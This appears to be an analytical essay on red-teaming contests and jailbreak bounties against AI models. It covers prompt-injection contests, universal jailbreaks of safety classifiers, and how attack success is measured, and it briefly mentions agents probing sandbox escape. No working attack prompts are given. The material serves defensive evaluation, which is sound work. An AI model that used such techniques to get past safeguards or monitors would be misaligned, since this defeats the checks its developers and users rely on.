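Participants who know a model's name can look up published attacks against it, or concentrate on a famous model for the prestige. In the agent challenge, Gray Swan hid the developer by giving each model one codename, such as Polaris or Capella, but participants could still tell one another which codename was easy to break. In the injection contest, Gray Swan shuffled the names separately for every participant, so these tips would have been useless to others. An experienced red-teamer may still recognise a model from the way it writes.

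Menu order can also affect the results, because casual visitors are likely to attack whichever model is already selected. The injection contest's interface listed the shuffled names alphabetically and selected the first one, so the default model was effectively random across participants and no model received extra attacks just for being at the top.

Prizes influence what participants do after their first success. If the organiser pays for the number of successful attacks, participants have a reason to reuse a working attack on as many models and targets as they can. This shows how widely the attack works, but it fills the log with near-copies. A prize for the first break of a particular model on a particular target encourages participants to try the combinations nobody has broken yet, which the organiser knows least about.

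The agent challenge rewarded both, and added prizes for speed, for newcomers' first breaks and for flagging harmless requests that a model had refused. The over-refusal prize is a good idea, since a contest that pays only for breaks gives participants no reason to report a model that refuses too much. In all, 161 people won money. The fourth-place finisher won $9,262, the most of anyone in the top ten, although fourth place paid only $1,250. The side prizes were clearly large enough to influence how people spent their time.

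Releasing targets in waves gives people a reason to come back and keeps early finishers from running out of work. The agent challenge had four weekly waves. The injection contest began with a pilot wave of four scenarios, which Dziemian and colleagues left out of the results. Two main waves followed, with 37 scenarios between them. A pilot lets the organiser find scoring faults before they affect the ranking.

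A model that joins a long contest late is harder to compare with the others. OpenAI's o3 entered the agent challenge towards the end and faced 13,958 attempts, compared with 118,905 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. Zou and colleagues warn that the late entry may have inflated o3's success rate of 2.5%. By then participants had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that had worked on other models. An organiser who has to add a model late could report its rate alongside the other models' rates for the same days.

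Participants in both agent contests saw results immediately and could revise their attacks. This is realistic for testing misuse, because someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot sees its replies, but less realistic for injection, where the attacker usually can't see what a stranger's agent did. The injection contest's interface also displayed the judges' scores. Seeing scores helps participants learn faster, but it also lets them tune their attacks to the grader's quirks, much as red-teamers in Anthropic's first bounty earned points from its rubric by padding their answers.

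### Counting attempts, submissions and duplicates

In the injection contest, each interaction with a model counted as an attempt. An attempt was judged only if the participant submitted it after seeing the response. In most scenarios, a program then checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored the visible reply.

Participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Of the submissions, 12.8% succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. The 12.8% rate partly measures how well people can tell whether their own attacks have worked. The 3.2% rate is closer to what a defender wants to know, but it counts all 204,000 unsubmitted attempts as failures. Some of them may have worked without the participant noticing or bothering to submit them, for instance because they had already broken that target.

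For the agent challenge, Zou and colleagues report average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect attacks and 12.7% overall. But 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%, so the averages must use a different denominator or weighting. Comparing the 12.7% with the injection contest's 3.2% would therefore wrongly suggest that agents had become four times as hard to break.

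Appeals introduce a smaller bias. In the agent challenge, an automated judge made the first decision, and participants could ask the UK AI Security Institute to review it. Appeals correct breaks the judge missed but do little about breaks it wrongly accepted, since participants gain nothing by appealing against their own successes.

Dziemian and colleagues also removed duplicates before calculating any rates. They used a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, to identify identical attacks and kept one copy for each pairing of model and scenario, so participants couldn't raise the totals by pasting the same text repeatedly. But changing a single character produces a new hash, so near-copies stayed in the data. They acknowledge that participants who kept repeating one strategy may have skewed their analysis of strategies, but they left those attempts in because they saw no clearly right way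 to remove them.

### Successes kept pace with attempts

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successes against the number of attempts for each model in the injection contest. The lines were roughly straight, which means that each model's success rate stayed fairly stable throughout the contest. About 1 in 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5, and about 1 in 12 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

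Overall, the models' lines neither flattened nor curved upwards. A line would flatten if the crowd were using up a model's handful of weaknesses, and curve upwards if participants were steadily getting better at attacking it. Some lines did become steeper for a while. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's SecAlign 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL all broke more often somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Sharp rises for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 coincided with the discovery of attack templates that worked across many scenarios.

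After 12,000 attempts, people were still breaking Opus 4.5 at about the same rate as before. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a model will hold up once it has survived the early attacks. But people had not found a technique that made Opus 4.5 suddenly easy to break.

However, a straight line can hide opposing trends. Participants probably improved with practice, which would raise the success rate, while those who had already broken the easy targets moved on to harder ones, which would lower it. The second wave also added new targets partway through, and without them the line might have flattened. The rate therefore depends on the crowd and the schedule as well as the models, which is a reason for caution in using it for statistical forecasts.

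Not every success reveals a new weakness, either, because a participant can add to the total by making small changes to one attack that already works. The roughly 60 successful attacks on Opus 4.5 all came from 13 of the 37 scenarios. To see whether attackers are running out of ideas, an organiser would need to plot distinct breaks against attempts. Dziemian and colleagues labelled the attempts with 27 strategies, so some version of that plot should be possible with data like theirs.

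### Fifty people did most of the attacking

The 50 most active of the injection contest's 464 participants, about 11%, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. They averaged around 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. The participant count therefore greatly overstates how many people tested these models seriously.

Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, but persistence seems from their data to have mattered at least as much. The top 50 participants on each measure accounted for about the same share of attempts, submissions and successes. If the same 50 people led on all three, their attempts succeeded no more often than other participants' did, and they were ahead because they made sixty times as many.

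The evidence for skill is stronger among attacks that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in at least three scenarios. One person supplied all of the largest group, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each supplied all of another group, and nine people contributed to the fifth. If the person behind the largest group had not taken part, the contest might have missed its most widely effective attack, and the models would have looked somewhat safer.

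A small group also led the agent challenge. The top five participants each finished with exactly 924 distinct breaks, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The 22 models and 44 behaviours made 968 pairings. If Gray Swan counted one break per pairing, as seems likely, each of the five broke about 95% of them. The identical scores suggest that they had reached an upper limit. The top ten participants, about one in 200, together produced about 14% of all successes.

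The differences between models hardly mattered in the end for those five people. They took longer on a model with an attack success rate of 1.5% than on one with a rate of 6.5%, but they broke nearly every behaviour on both. Averages over a large crowd describe how well a model resists a typical participant. The developer of a model with dangerous capabilities has more reason to worry about the best few attackers, so an organiser should publish how long they needed for each model. Those times would also show whether the strongest attackers were still taking part as the pool of capable red-teamers shrinks.

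### Uneven effort and copied attacks

Participants in an open contest choose their own targets, so some models receive more attempts than others. In the injection contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5, which was harder to break, received 12,000. In the agent challenge, the harder models mostly received more attempts, perhaps because people stayed with a hard model until they broke it. The three models with the lowest attack success rates each received 98,000 to 119,000 attempts, and the three with the highest each received 57,000 to 76,000.

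Dziemian and colleagues argue that the ranking reflects differences between the models rather than uneven attention from attackers. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and success rates had no clear relationship with the number of people. This supports their argument only weakly, because 50 participants did nearly nine tenths of the work. Two models could each have 150 attackers and still receive very different amounts of time from the best ones.

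Dziemian and colleagues got better evidence after the contest by running the same 2,679 successful attacks against every model, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that can't process images. Opus 4.5 again did best, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Qwen3 VL did worst at 53%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last in the contest, moved up slightly with 45%. The set favours models that were hard to break, since it contains 344 attacks developed against Gemini and only 44 developed against Opus, but the gap between 2.5% and 45% is too wide for this bias to explain fully.

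In the same test, the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A participant who breaks the strongest model can therefore reuse the attack on weaker ones and expect several more successes. The weaker models' attack success rates may then partly reflect effort spent on a stronger one.

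Because attacks can be copied, each contest also leaves later attackers better equipped. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks from the agent challenge and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. A single try broke between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries per behaviour, the figure approached 100% for most models. Participants in the contest itself, who did not have this collection, had needed an average of about 29 attempts for each success.

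Gray Swan gave the full attack data to the labs that co-sponsored the agent challenge, and they can use it to test and improve their next models. If a sponsor's model does better in a later contest, the improvement may come partly from preparation against familiar attacks. Finding out how far it extends would require new kinds of attack.

### How a contest differs from deployment

For the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to turn off the classifiers and filters they would normally run. They also disabled extended reasoning on most models, to be fair to those that lack it. In the later test, 30% of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded with reasoning on, compared with 35% with it off. Attacks might therefore succeed less often against the full service that customers use than they did in the contest.

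The rules also helped attackers by letting them read the conversation up to the point of attack and telling them exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers would have to find these things out first. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection. The bound doesn't cover attacks that unfold over several exchanges, which the contest excluded and which might work better.

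Some successes were also partly luck. The judges scored each submission once, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again comparatively often, but the researchers report only that at least half did. An attack that works half the time is still useful to someone who can try it twice, but an organiser looking for dependable methods should require several successes in a row.

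All of this affects the absolute rates more than the ranking. CAISI suggests that contests can help customers compare the risks of different models, and large gaps, such as the one between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are probably informative. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment. Customers also may not be able to use the whole ranking, because Gray Swan kept seven of the 22 models in the agent challenge anonymous in the published results at the developers' request.

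### The October 2026 relaunch

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with a new injection challenge called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. The challenge offered $300,000 in prizes, the largest pool yet according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, and 7.5 times that of the earlier injection contest. Gray Swan added new scenarios each week until November 2.

The relaunch partly addresses the difficulty of finding capable attackers. Kahn reports that beginners can now practise on easier challenges between major contests and earn training certificates, and that Gray Swan can invite the best performers to work on private tests. Fredrikson believes that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. It is not yet clear whether these newcomers will produce original attacks or mainly add to the number of casual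 participants.

Contest design now also includes safety rules. A human must operate each agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The company attacks its own simulated environments before the contest to see whether an agent could escape, and monitors the agents during it.

Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on the public Arena is a "guardrailed" version, while private contests sometimes use models without guardrails. "Guardrailed" could refer to refusal training alone or to a full set of classifiers. The earlier injection contest was also public but ran without the vendors' filters, so organisers should list which safeguards were switched on.

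The newest results on Gray Swan's public tracker in early December came from Hazard Hunt, a separate contest that ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, with 24 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest break rate, at 0.3% per attempt, though even at that rate a crowd would break it about 30 times in 10,000 attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 11.4%. The highest rate was 38 times the lowest, compared with 17 times in the injection contest and about four times in the agent challenge. This growing ratio is only a hint that the gap between the best-defended models and the rest is widening, because the contests had different targets and the tracker also gives totals that count each user message as an attempt.

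## Running a bounty against one defended system

A bounty puts all the attackers on one system, usually a new set of classifiers or a model that a company is about to release. The organiser writes a fixed list of forbidden questions or tasks, gives participants access to the defended model, and pays most for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across the whole list. The organiser learns whether anyone succeeded and roughly how much work it took. The target also receives far more attempts than it would in a contest. For example, one of Anthropic's classifier systems received 695,000 queries, more than eight times the average for a model in Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge.

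### Entry, prizes and bans

Inviting participants lets the organiser vet people before giving them an unreleased model and a list of questions about weapons. It also limits how many people take part. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 privately in 2026, its verification requirements limited the number of jailbreak attempts. Open entry brings in more people but shows the questions to all of them.

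Anthropic's top prize rose from $15,000 in the first bounty to $25,000 for a test of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). By the last of the tests that Anthropic published in January 2026, it was $35,000.

A larger prize may only make up for worse odds. Suppose a skilled participant has a 1 in 50 chance of winning $35,000 with 40 hours of work. If better classifiers cut the chance to 1 in 250, the expected pay drops from $17.50 an hour to $3.50, and people with other ways to earn money will leave. A strong defence can therefore attract less effort from skilled participants than a weak one, which makes its clean record weaker evidence that it is secure. Anthropic had a version of this problem with Fable 5. Nobody was winning the private bounty, so the company continued it as hourly paid work, partly to keep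 participants engaged.

The organiser also has to decide whether to ban accounts during the test. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout its public demo in February 2025. In a live service, it could update the classifiers after finding a weakness and investigate users who repeatedly set them off.

Suspending these measures makes sense for testing the classifiers, because bans would remove the most persistent attackers first. But it leaves out a defence that might have caught many of them. The participants whose queries Anthropic counted in its later tests had more than 5% of their queries blocked. The final system blocked 0.05% of queries in ordinary traffic, so these accounts would have stood out, with at least a hundred times the normal block rate. A determined attacker can still open new accounts after a ban. An organiser could measure both defences at once by recording when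 its normal rules would have closed each account but leaving it open.

### Counting the attackers and their hours

Free access to a capable model attracts people who want it for other purposes. To exclude them, Anthropic counts a participant's queries as red-teaming only if the classifiers blocked more than 5% of those queries. For the later tests, Anthropic also replaced API credits with free access to one designated version of the model, partly to prevent misuse.

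The filter is crude because it counts either all of a participant's queries or none of them. If a participant sends 1,000 queries, of which 60 are blocked attacks and 400 are homework, all 1,000 count toward the total. A careful attacker who has only 4% of queries blocked adds nothing, although that person may be the most dangerous in the programme. Publishing the totals with and without the filter would show how much it changes them.

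Hours of effort are harder to count than queries. For its final system, Anthropic estimated total effort from its logs in five-minute blocks. If any activity in a block counts as five minutes, someone who thinks for an afternoon and then sends one query adds five minutes to the total, while someone who leaves a script running overnight adds eight hours. Participants report how long a particular jailbreak took to develop, and they may forget hours, include time spent on failed ideas, or understate the time to look skilful.

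The total hours of attacks a system faced can far exceed the development time, which is how long a successful attacker needed. For example, a system could withstand 3,000 hours of attacks in total and still be broken by one person after 30 hours of work.

### The first bounty and the public demo

Anthropic's first bounty ran for two months against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, about 16 hours each, trying to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten with a single jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

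Anthropic then opened a demo to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Participants could see whether an automated grader had passed each answer. There was no prize until February 5, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort.

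Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged only the team's jailbreak to be universal. It called another borderline because the participant had to feed in parts of the answer to the last question and substantially change the jailbreak for some of the others. The other two entrants also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total, including extra prizes for the two who had not qualified for the original ones.

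The prize money averaged about $15 for each hour of collective effort, although most participants earned nothing. The bounty gave Anthropic a clear answer about its classifiers. All four successful methods would have been equally useful to someone who needed only those eight answers, but a universal method is more likely to work on a new set of questions.

The bounty and the demo involved similar amounts of effort but had opposite results. Several differences could explain this. The demo was open to everyone, had two fewer questions, and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic had also revised its classifiers after the bounty to refuse fewer harmless requests. The company points to the grader, which gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker could get. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to test an answer by following it, which is slow and difficult. Because so much changed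 at once, the two results don't show which change mattered.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that the first bounty produced no universal jailbreaks and that the demo produced one. In its 2026 summary of the work, the company writes, apparently in error, that a bug bounty produced one.

The grader made some mistakes, though probably too few to affect the main result. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. Most people affected tried again. The company also regraded the submissions of the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, because a single error there could have changed how many people finished.

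### Partial breaks and partial pay

The software developer Simon Willison objected that rewarding only universal jailbreaks hides partial ones, since a participant who can get answers to six out of eight questions can't claim a reward.

A report on the demo that mentioned only universal jailbreaks would have listed one success and left out how far other participants got. Anthropic reports 339 participants, and its chart shows the same number passing the first question, so the count seems to include only people who got at least one answer that the grader considered harmful. Six people passed the seventh question, and four passed the eighth.

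Willison's objection is strongest when the organiser relies on what participants choose to submit. An organiser that keeps full logs can grade the answers itself and find partial breaks that nobody claimed, if it's willing to pay for the grading. In the demo, this happened automatically because participants had to have each answer graded to move to the next level.

One drawback of paying for partial success is that if six answers earn nearly as much as eight, a participant may submit the method immediately instead of spending another week on the last two questions. The organiser then learns about more weaknesses but less about whether a universal jailbreak is possible. A developer repairing a prototype probably benefits most from a long list of partial breaks, while one about to release a model has more reason to pay for a universal jailbreak.

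In its second-generation tests, Anthropic paid according to the number of questions answered. It later changed the scale to pay more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that got fewer answers. It also added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail an undefended model would give. If the bonuses compound, eight such answers increase the payment by about 48%.

### Four defences, tested in turn

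Anthropic's January 2026 paper covers four systems. The older design has one classifier that checks prompts and another that checks answers without the prompt. After finding attacks that got past it, Anthropic built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The two-stage system screens every exchange with an exchange classifier that takes little compute, then sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The final system does the first screening with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes.

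People attacked all four systems with eight questions. A high-risk break again means that a system answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail.

| System | Model protected | Queries | High-risk breaks | Answered all eight | Reported development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
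| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 in the bounty | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Final | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk break |

The number of universal jailbreaks falls from four to one to none, but participants sent three times as many queries to the older design as to the exchange classifier. The older design had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, or one per 174,000, so the exchange classifier's one in 226,000 is only a slight improvement. Development time rose more, from 27 to 100 hours, but the second figure is one participant's estimate for one attack.

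The protected models also differ. Anthropic doubts that this matters much when comparing the first two systems, because its earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. That is plausible, since the classifiers did most of the blocking in Anthropic's synthetic test of the first generation.

Changes to the bounty are a bigger problem for comparing the exchange classifier with the two-stage system. Between the two tests, Anthropic introduced the new payment scale, the replacement questions and the practice material. Practice would tend to increase the number of breaks. Lower pay for narrower attacks would tend to reduce it, because people had less reason to submit a method that answered six questions. The two effects could cancel out, but readers can't tell from the published counts whether they did.

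### The experts outside the bounty

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries. Anthropic adds in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find them, with substantial effort and automated tools. It doesn't identify the red-teamers. It thanks the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions of the classifiers, but doesn't link any of these organisations to this result.

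This is unusually direct evidence that a bounty can miss jailbreaks that exist. Participants made hundreds of thousands of queries, with a top prize of $35,000, and found none of them. The experts who did most likely had better tools, more experience or more time to spend on a single method. A larger crowd of the same kind might never have found the same jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the experts needed, though even a rough figure would show how much bounty effort was equivalent to an hour of expert work.

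The footnote applies only to the two-stage system, so it isn't evidence that experts have broken the final one. The new probe may well have made their task harder. Anthropic estimates that the final system faced 1,736 hours of red-teaming over about 198,000 attempts, which produced one high-risk break and no universal jailbreak. However, that is about a third as many attempts as the two-stage system received, and that system's clean record in the bounty was misleading. Having the same experts attack the final system with the same tools for a similar length of time would be more informative than another 100,000 attempts from the crowd.

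People attacking a running service can also find faults unrelated to how well the classifiers recognise harmful text. Anthropic found during development and red-teaming that bugs in its infrastructure could act as jailbreaks. Even a correct classification doesn't help if a configuration error stops the service from acting on it. Tests on a saved set of prompts would usually miss such an error because they run the classifier separately from the rest of the service.

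### The bounty before Fable 5

The Fable 5 bounty tested safeguards against cyberattacks, which are harder to reduce to forbidden questions, so it used practical tasks such as exploiting a vulnerability, creating ransomware or compromising a target system. Many dangerous skills are also part of ordinary security work. Anthropic blocks exploit development and penetration testing on Fable 5 because it can't yet reliably tell an authorised professional from a criminal.

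Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This precaution is valuable because an organiser could otherwise mistake a failure caused by the agent's lack of skill for a successful defence.

Anthropic and Gray Swan ran the bounty in two parts. In the public part, participants attacked a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The roughly 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours published at Fable 5's launch all come from this part, as do the two task-specific jailbreaks, which were both on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. In the private part, vetted participants made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded.

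Using a stand-in model let Anthropic open the test to a crowd without giving participants access to the new model. The two models had the same classifier, and Anthropic trained their probes on the same data. But each probe reads the internal activity of its own model, so an attack could get past one and fail against the other. Anthropic lists this difference among its reasons for caution, along with the small number of attempts on Fable 5.

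The bounty's rules also limited what people could try. Participants worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They could write their own system prompt and call other models for help, but the tested model had to do all the key intellectual work. Participants had no direct access to the model's programming interface, which prevented highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real attacker using Fable 5 through that interface would face neither restriction.

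Anthropic's own automated attacker did not have the second restriction. It could take up to 400 turns with the target and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 5% of the tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, each with its normal safeguards. This is good evidence that the new safeguards are much stronger. Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

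Outside specialists got further than the crowd on some measures. Within a few hours, red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, though not to complete long tasks reliably. The institute called these results interim. It had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so it warned against using the time taken as a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness.

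Trajectory Labs, a contracted testing company, used one strategy to make Opus 4.8, running with Fable 5's safeguards, exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. It had developed the strategy on an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the version Anthropic launched. The strategy was not a universal jailbreak. But the crowd's 100,000 attempts had succeeded only on simpler tasks, so the specialists' work added to what the bounty had shown.

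Other testers had less success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established jailbreaks on a ransomware task and failed. ALICE, another testing company, found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests but couldn't get Opus 4.8 to complete any task. An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks with single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. That test used known attacks, so its result doesn't contradict the UK institute's discovery of a new one within hours.

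Before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The bounty was not designed to measure this modest standard. Five experts working eight hours a day for five days would put in 200 hours. The crowd put in about five times as much, but that time was spread across many people who couldn't use their usual tools. The specialists' tests are closer to Anthropic's standard, and they suggest that a few days of skilled work was enough for partial success.

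### Which results companies publish

Anthropic has not continued to give bounty figures with every release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, instead gives results from contracted testers and automated attacks. In about 74 hours of testing, with more than 6,500 requests, Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 and obtained no complete exploit from that model alone.

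It did report 11 possible breaks on four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had supplied only material its rules allow. In four of the 11 sessions, the testers still ended up with a working exploit, after a weaker model had done the critical remaining work. These sessions wouldn't have counted under the June bounty's rules, which required the tested model to do the key intellectual work itself. Anthropic expects less capable models would produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 gave the testers little help beyond what other tools already allowed. To confirm that, someone would need to run the weaker model on the same tasks without Fable 5.1.

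10a Labs sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained partly on techniques from its public contests, and got no working exploits in 24 scenarios with known software vulnerabilities. It also tried 100 harmful questions and 100 with both harmful and legitimate uses, and got useful information for two, both from the second group.

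Contracted tests have an advantage over a bounty for comparing releases, because a bounty's crowd changes every time. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs used the same tasks that Anthropic had reported on for Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, so some of the same attackers faced the same list. But two companies can't provide the variety of a crowd, and the developer selects and pays them.

Anthropic's headline claim changed too. For Fable 5, it reported that the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Its example of that severity is a universal jailbreak that is easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra capability. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to find might not qualify, so readers can't treat the two claims as equivalent.

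Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and said its safeguards were as strong as those of the previous model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 also blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Both claims can be true if the classifiers have become more accurate. But a system that blocks so much less differs from the one participants attacked in June, so the earlier bounty can't show that the new safeguards are equally strong. People would have to attack Fable 5.2 to test that, preferably with the same tasks and prizes.

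OpenAI's bounties have focused on biology. In 2025, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get past all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The second prize partly answers Willison's objection, since it rewards a set of attacks that together cover the whole list. A team that gets nine answers out of ten is still not guaranteed any payment. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's defence for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also works in two stages. A fast classifier identifies sensitive topics such as biology, and one that takes more compute then examines the exchanges the first one flags.

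OpenAI's bounty announcements list what it will pay for, which helps in judging how seriously it takes the risk, but they don't show how well its models held up. To assess that, outsiders would need to know the number of active participants, their attempts and hours, and any partial breaks. Participants under non-disclosure agreements can't share this information.

Anthropic's record is more informative, partly because it includes failures. It published the demo's universal jailbreak within three days of the demo's end, and it disclosed that experts had beaten the two-stage system when it could have reported only the clean bounty result. Still, a company that decides after each bounty whether to publish the figures can leave out the worst ones. It could remove that doubt by committing to a publication date and a list of figures before the bounty starts.

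## Expressing resistance as a rate, a time or a cost

An organiser who has graded the answers and logged the effort still has to choose a unit for the result. Five measures are in common use:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | successful attempts ÷ all attempts |
| Success within k attempts | requests with at least one success in k tries ÷ all requests; equal to 1 − (1 − p)^k if every try succeeds independently with probability p |
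| Discovery rate | distinct serious breaks ÷ queries × 1,000 |
| Time to a universal jailbreak | expert hours, summed over everyone attacking, until the first one works |
| Cost of a universal jailbreak | price per attempt × attempts per candidate attack × candidates tried |

### Why a low success rate protects so little

In Gray Swan's injection contest, about 0.5% of attacks on the most resistant model succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts and about a 92% chance after 500 (1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92). Cutting the rate to 0.05% only raises the number of attempts needed for the same 92% chance to about 5,000. That helps if something limits the number of attempts, such as account bans or the attacker's patience, but a script can send 5,000 prompts overnight.

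Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose a model always answers one of 200 forbidden requests and never answers the other 199. The attack success rate is also 0.5%, but an attacker who needs an answer to one of the 199 will fail however long they try.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, an automated study of three Anthropic models, most successful attacks worked within the first one or two rounds of refinement, and further rounds added little. If each round had had the same chance of success, the successes would have been spread more evenly. A person who learns from refusals can instead become more likely to succeed over time.

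The average success rate on a single try can stay the same while more requests succeed at least once over many tries. In one experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two older Llama 2 models under 49 settings that varied the randomness of the answers, and collected 49 answers per request under each setting. The success rate on a single try stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because many requests that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance on each try, and 49 tries were often enough for one to succeed.

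*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, using the default randomness of a popular program for running open models. With one answer per request, none of the three graders recorded a success. With 100 answers per request, a language model judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and the researchers' own informal reading put the figure at about 42%. The model is small and old, and nobody has validated that judge for this use, so the percentages are a poor guide to current commercial systems. The results do show that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request over 100 tries.

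Studies also differ in what they count as an attempt. In the automated study of Anthropic's models, one attempt with the repeated-rewriting attack could contain up to 96 prompts, in eight parallel streams of 12 rounds. The 4.7% success rate against Claude Fable 5 is therefore closer to a rate of success within 96 prompts than to a rate per prompt. In the injection contest, an attempt was a single interaction. Comparing the 4.7% directly with the contest's 0.5% would make Fable 5 look nine times as vulnerable as the contest's best model, but much of the gap could come from the different definitions of an attempt.

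### Thirteen breaks against two

A discovery rate avoids part of this problem because it counts distinct breaks, so an attacker can't raise it by repeating a break that already works. Anthropic uses this rate as the main measure for comparing its classifier systems, which received very different amounts of attention from attackers. Its older design had 13 high-risk breaks in 695,000 queries, or 0.0187 per thousand. The exchange classifier had two in 226,000, or 0.0088 per thousand. Anthropic concludes that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust.

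It gives no margins of error for these rates. The intervals and tests below are an original calculation from Anthropic's counts, not Anthropic's own. They treat breaks as Poisson events, which means that breaks occur independently and at a constant average rate per query. On that assumption, the exact 95% interval is 6.9 to 22.2 for a count of 13 and 0.24 to 7.2 for a count of two. Dividing by the number of queries, in thousands, gives the interval for each rate:

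| System | Breaks | Queries | Breaks per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals for the first two systems overlap almost completely. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, so the two counts need a direct test. The systems had 15 breaks in total, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If the two designs were equally strong, each break would have a 24.5% chance of being against the exchange classifier. That newer design would then have two or fewer of the 15 breaks, as it did here, about 25% of the time, so the counts alone do not settle which design is stronger.

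The results also don't show that the designs are equal. The best single estimate is still that the exchange classifier breaks about half as often, plausibly because it can see context that the older design missed. But Anthropic would have needed roughly 1.7 million queries on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size with a one-sided 5% test.

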